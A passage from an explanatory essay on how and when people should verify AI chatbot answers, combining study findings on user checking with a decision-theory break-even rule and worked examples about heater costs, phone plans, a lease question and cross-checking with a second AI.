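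| What students described | Start (of 100) | End (of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem themselves to check the AI | 25 | 30 |
| Tracing the AI's steps | 34 | 26 |
| Consulting course materials | 13 | 16 |
| Consulting online sources | 8 | 14 |
| Checking very little, or only in some cases | 5 | 12 |

Solving the problem again became more common than reading the steps. These students were learning to solve such problems anyway, so doing this was less of an extra burden for them than it would be for someone who only wants an answer. The rise in minimal checking may partly reflect new users, since the share of students who had never used AI for mechanics fell from 33% to 6% over the semester. Geng and colleagues used language models to sort the answers into categories and have not yet compared the results with a human's sorting, so small changes in the table may mean little.

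Self-reports are also unreliable because people misremember what they did and want to seem careful. Researchers who watch what people do see less checking than people report. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people inspected ChatGPT's references more than those of any other chatbot, yet they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

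*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. The share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude had produced a document, a program or another finished piece of work, and the share in which they questioned Claude's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. People may trust work that looks finished, but the researchers point out that users may also have tested it somewhere else, for example by running the program.

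Conversation logs miss checks that users do on paper or in their heads, such as putting x = 9 back into an equation or seeing at once that 600 square feet is too big for a bathroom. Logs can also make a user seem more careful than she was, because a request to explain a step may come from confusion rather than doubt.

Yazan and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a browser extension that recorded which pages people visited while they answered. They found that some people checked regardless of the question and others never did. People's existing opinions of chatbots predicted checking better than the answer's properties did. The extension couldn't record checks done mentally or on paper, and participants may have checked more than they would at home because they had just installed tracking software and had a search button below every answer.

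*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzes 489,283 pairs of an AI's answer and the user's next message. It also found that checking and challenging were concentrated in some conversations, but the logs can't show whether those conversations involved warier people or more doubtful answers. A user who checks everything or nothing uses her effort badly, because she treats an answer about a film's running time the same as one about a dose of medicine.

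### When a check is worth making

A simple rule from decision theory compares what a check saves on average with what it costs. A check pays when

p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R

p is the chance that the answer is wrong, h is the detection rate, and L is the loss the reader avoids by catching the error. c is the time or effort the check takes, f is the false alarm rate, and R is the loss from rejecting a right answer. L, c and R must be in the same unit, such as minutes.

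Suppose a check takes one minute, catches 60% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of right answers. An undetected error would waste an hour of the user's time, and a false alarm would waste five minutes. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes per answer on average and takes 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5, or about 1.5 minutes, so the user saves time overall. If only 1% are wrong, checking saves 0.36 minutes and still takes about 1.5, so the user loses time overall.

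Rearranging the rule gives the error rate at which a check breaks even:

p = (c + f·R) ÷ (h·L + f·R)

For this check, that is 1.5 ÷ 36.5, or about 4.1%. All the numbers are invented, but changing some of them shows how much the result depends on them.

| Check | Pays when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| The one-minute check | 4.1% |
| The same, but an error would cost ten hours | 0.4% |
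| The same as the first, but it catches only 30% of errors | 8.1% |
| Solving again in 10 minutes, catching 90% but with 40% false alarms | 21% |

The last row uses roughly the rates of the weaker solver from the earlier section, who got 60% of problems right and seldom repeated the solution's mistake. She catches more errors than the one-minute check, but solving the problem again takes time and raises false alarms, so it is worthwhile only when about one answer in five is wrong or when a mistake would waste much more than an hour.

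The rule also implies that one check can be enough. If 5% of answers are wrong, an answer that passes the one-minute check has about a 2.3% chance of being wrong. That is below the 4.1% needed to justify a second check of the same quality, even if the second check were just as good at catching the errors that the first one missed.

However, users seldom know p. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% remembered at least one inaccurate AI answer in the previous 30 days, but people can count only the errors they noticed, and those who never check will notice the fewest. An AI tool could display a confidence figure, and one of their interviewees wanted this to decide "how much research I should put in myself". But the interviewees disagreed about what such a figure meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the proportion of the answer that was right, and one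 thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked.

Users may also misjudge h. In the survey, 79% were at least moderately confident that they could evaluate an AI's accuracy, and most of the engineering students believed they could tell whether an AI's solution was correct. Someone who thinks she catches 60% of errors but catches only 30% will make checks that aren't worth the effort and, worse, will put too much trust in the answers that pass.

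The loss, L, is easier to judge. A user usually knows whether she is just curious or about to spend money, and the table shows that a tenfold change in L moves the break-even point about tenfold. Even with no idea of p, she can do quick checks routinely and save slow ones for answers where an error would cause a large loss.

### Three kinds of request

Suppose a user asks an AI what it costs to run a 2-kilowatt heater for five hours a day over 30 days, when electricity costs 25 pence per kilowatt-hour (the energy a 1-kilowatt appliance uses in an hour). The right answer is 2 × 5 × 30 × £0.25 = £75. If the AI gives £750, she can reject it by comparing it with her usual bill. If it gives £57, that comparison won't help, but she can repeat the multiplication on a calculator in half a minute. A novice can do both checks if she understands what a kilowatt-hour is.

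Suppose the calculator check catches 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of right answers, and each false alarm takes a minute to sort out. If the user is only curious and a wrong answer would waste five minutes, checking is worthwhile when more than 12% of such answers are wrong. If she is choosing a heating system and a mistake would be as bad as losing five hours, checking is worthwhile when more than about one answer in 500 is wrong.

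Neither check would reveal that the heater's thermostat switches it off half the time, which would make the real cost about £37.50. The arithmetic would be correct, but it would wrongly assume that the heater runs constantly. To find that out, she would have to ask what the AI had assumed, or read her electricity meter before and after a day's use.

Suppose one phone plan costs £10 a month plus 5 pence a minute, another costs £4 plus 8 pence a minute, and a user asks when they cost the same. The AI solves an equation and gives 46 minutes. She can check this without reading the equation by working out the cost of each plan at 46 minutes. The first costs £12.30 and the second £7.68, so the answer is wrong. The AI added 5 and 8 when it should have subtracted 5 from 8. The right answer is 200 minutes, when both plans cost £20. If she also wants to know which is cheaper for heavy users, she can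 try 300 minutes, when the first plan costs £25 and the second £28.

Of the three requests, this one gives a novice the best check, because substituting the answer into the equation takes only arithmetic. The check fails when the AI claims that a problem has no solution, since there is then nothing to substitute. The user could graph both sides of the equation and look for where they cross, although a crossing might lie outside the visible part of the graph. Otherwise she has to solve the problem again or ask someone who can.

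Suppose a tenant asks an AI whether she can leave her flat six months early without paying a penalty. The AI writes two pages, quoting a clause from her lease and mentioning a housing law, and concludes that she can. She can't plug the answer back in to test it, and there is no quantity to estimate. To work out the answer independently, she would need to know the law.

She can still check the parts she knows about or can look up. She can compare the quoted clause with her copy of the lease and check that the AI has the dates right. She can look up the law, though she may have to find it herself. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the relevant AI answers attributed a claim to a source, but only 1.33% contained a web address. She can also test the argument on a case where she knows the answer. If the same reasoning would let any tenant leave at any time, notice periods would have no purpose,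 so something in the argument must be wrong.

A novice has no check that will settle whether the clause and the law together lead to the conclusion. She can ask why each step follows, but she may accept a bad reason. Paying for help could therefore be more worthwhile than reading carefully. Suppose an error would do her as much harm as losing ten hours, and a false alarm as much as losing half an hour. If she reads for 20 minutes, catches 10% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of sound arguments, reading is worthwhile only when more than 37% of such answers are wrong. An adviser who costs the equivalent of an hour, catches 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 2% of sound arguments is worth consulting when more than 11% are wrong.

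### Asking an AI to check

A user without an adviser can ask the same AI to look for mistakes, or can give the problem to a different AI. This takes little time and almost no knowledge, yet comparing chatbots was one of the least common checks in the survey by Warren and colleagues.

Older models were poor at finding errors in worked solutions. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked for the first faulty step. The best model identified that step in 55% of solutions to school-level problems and 43% of solutions to harder ones, compared with 18% and 10% for random guessing. Even when the models also received a correct solution, the best scores were 64% and 50%.

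Those models are out of date, and current ones solve much harder problems. They may not have improved as much at finding errors, because Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the mistake in someone else's solution. One model, Llama 3.1-405B, solved about 97% of problems from the school-level collection but located the first error in only half of the wrong solutions. The study scored the location of the error, but a model that names the wrong step may still correctly warn the user that the answer is wrong. The study also included only wrong solutions, so it gives no false alarm rate.

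More recent evidence is mixed. In the 2026 classroom study, Google's Gemini watched children's Scratch programs and missed two-thirds of the errors. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI source, such as a second chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine, tended to answer more accurately, while those who visited ordinary web pages did not. People chose whether to consult another AI, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

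The way Yazan and colleagues chose the wrong answers may also explain part of this result. For each question, they picked the most common misleading answer from search results, so anyone who searched the web was likely to find the same mistake. The chatbot had given both the right and the wrong answer to each question when the researchers ran it repeatedly. A second AI, or the same one in a new conversation, therefore had some chance of disagreeing with the wrong answer.

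A second AI, like a reader who solves the problem again, is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose that two AIs are each wrong on 5% of problems, and that when the first is wrong, the second makes the same mistake half the time and is otherwise right. They will disagree on 5 problems in 100, and the first AI will be wrong on half of those. When they agree, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 5% to about 2.6%. If the second AI always made the same mistakes as the first, that chance would stay at 5%.

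She should probably give the second AI the original problem without the first AI's solution, so that it has the best chance of making different mistakes. For the same reason, a person does better to solve a problem before reading a solution. But if she asks the second AI to judge the finished solution, it might point to the faulty step.

Some people treat an AI's verdict as a starting point. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes 22 people who used AI and manual tools to check claims in data-driven articles. Nine usually ran the AI check first and then confirmed its verdict by hand with a chart or table, while six worked by hand first and used AI as a supplement. One person who began with the AI check switched mainly to charts after it gave a wrong verdict. They all had the data in front of them, though, which a user with a two-page legal argument does not. The decision rule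 also leaves out the fact that people get less practice in judging for themselves when they hand the judgement to an AI, as some of the students whom Fan and Chang taught to evaluate AI drafts did.

When two AIs disagree, the user can compare their solutions and look for the first line where they differ. For the bathroom floor, both might reach 7,200 square inches, but then one divides by 12 and the other by 144. She then only has to find out how many square inches are in a square foot, rather than judge a whole solution, and she can look that up or draw it.
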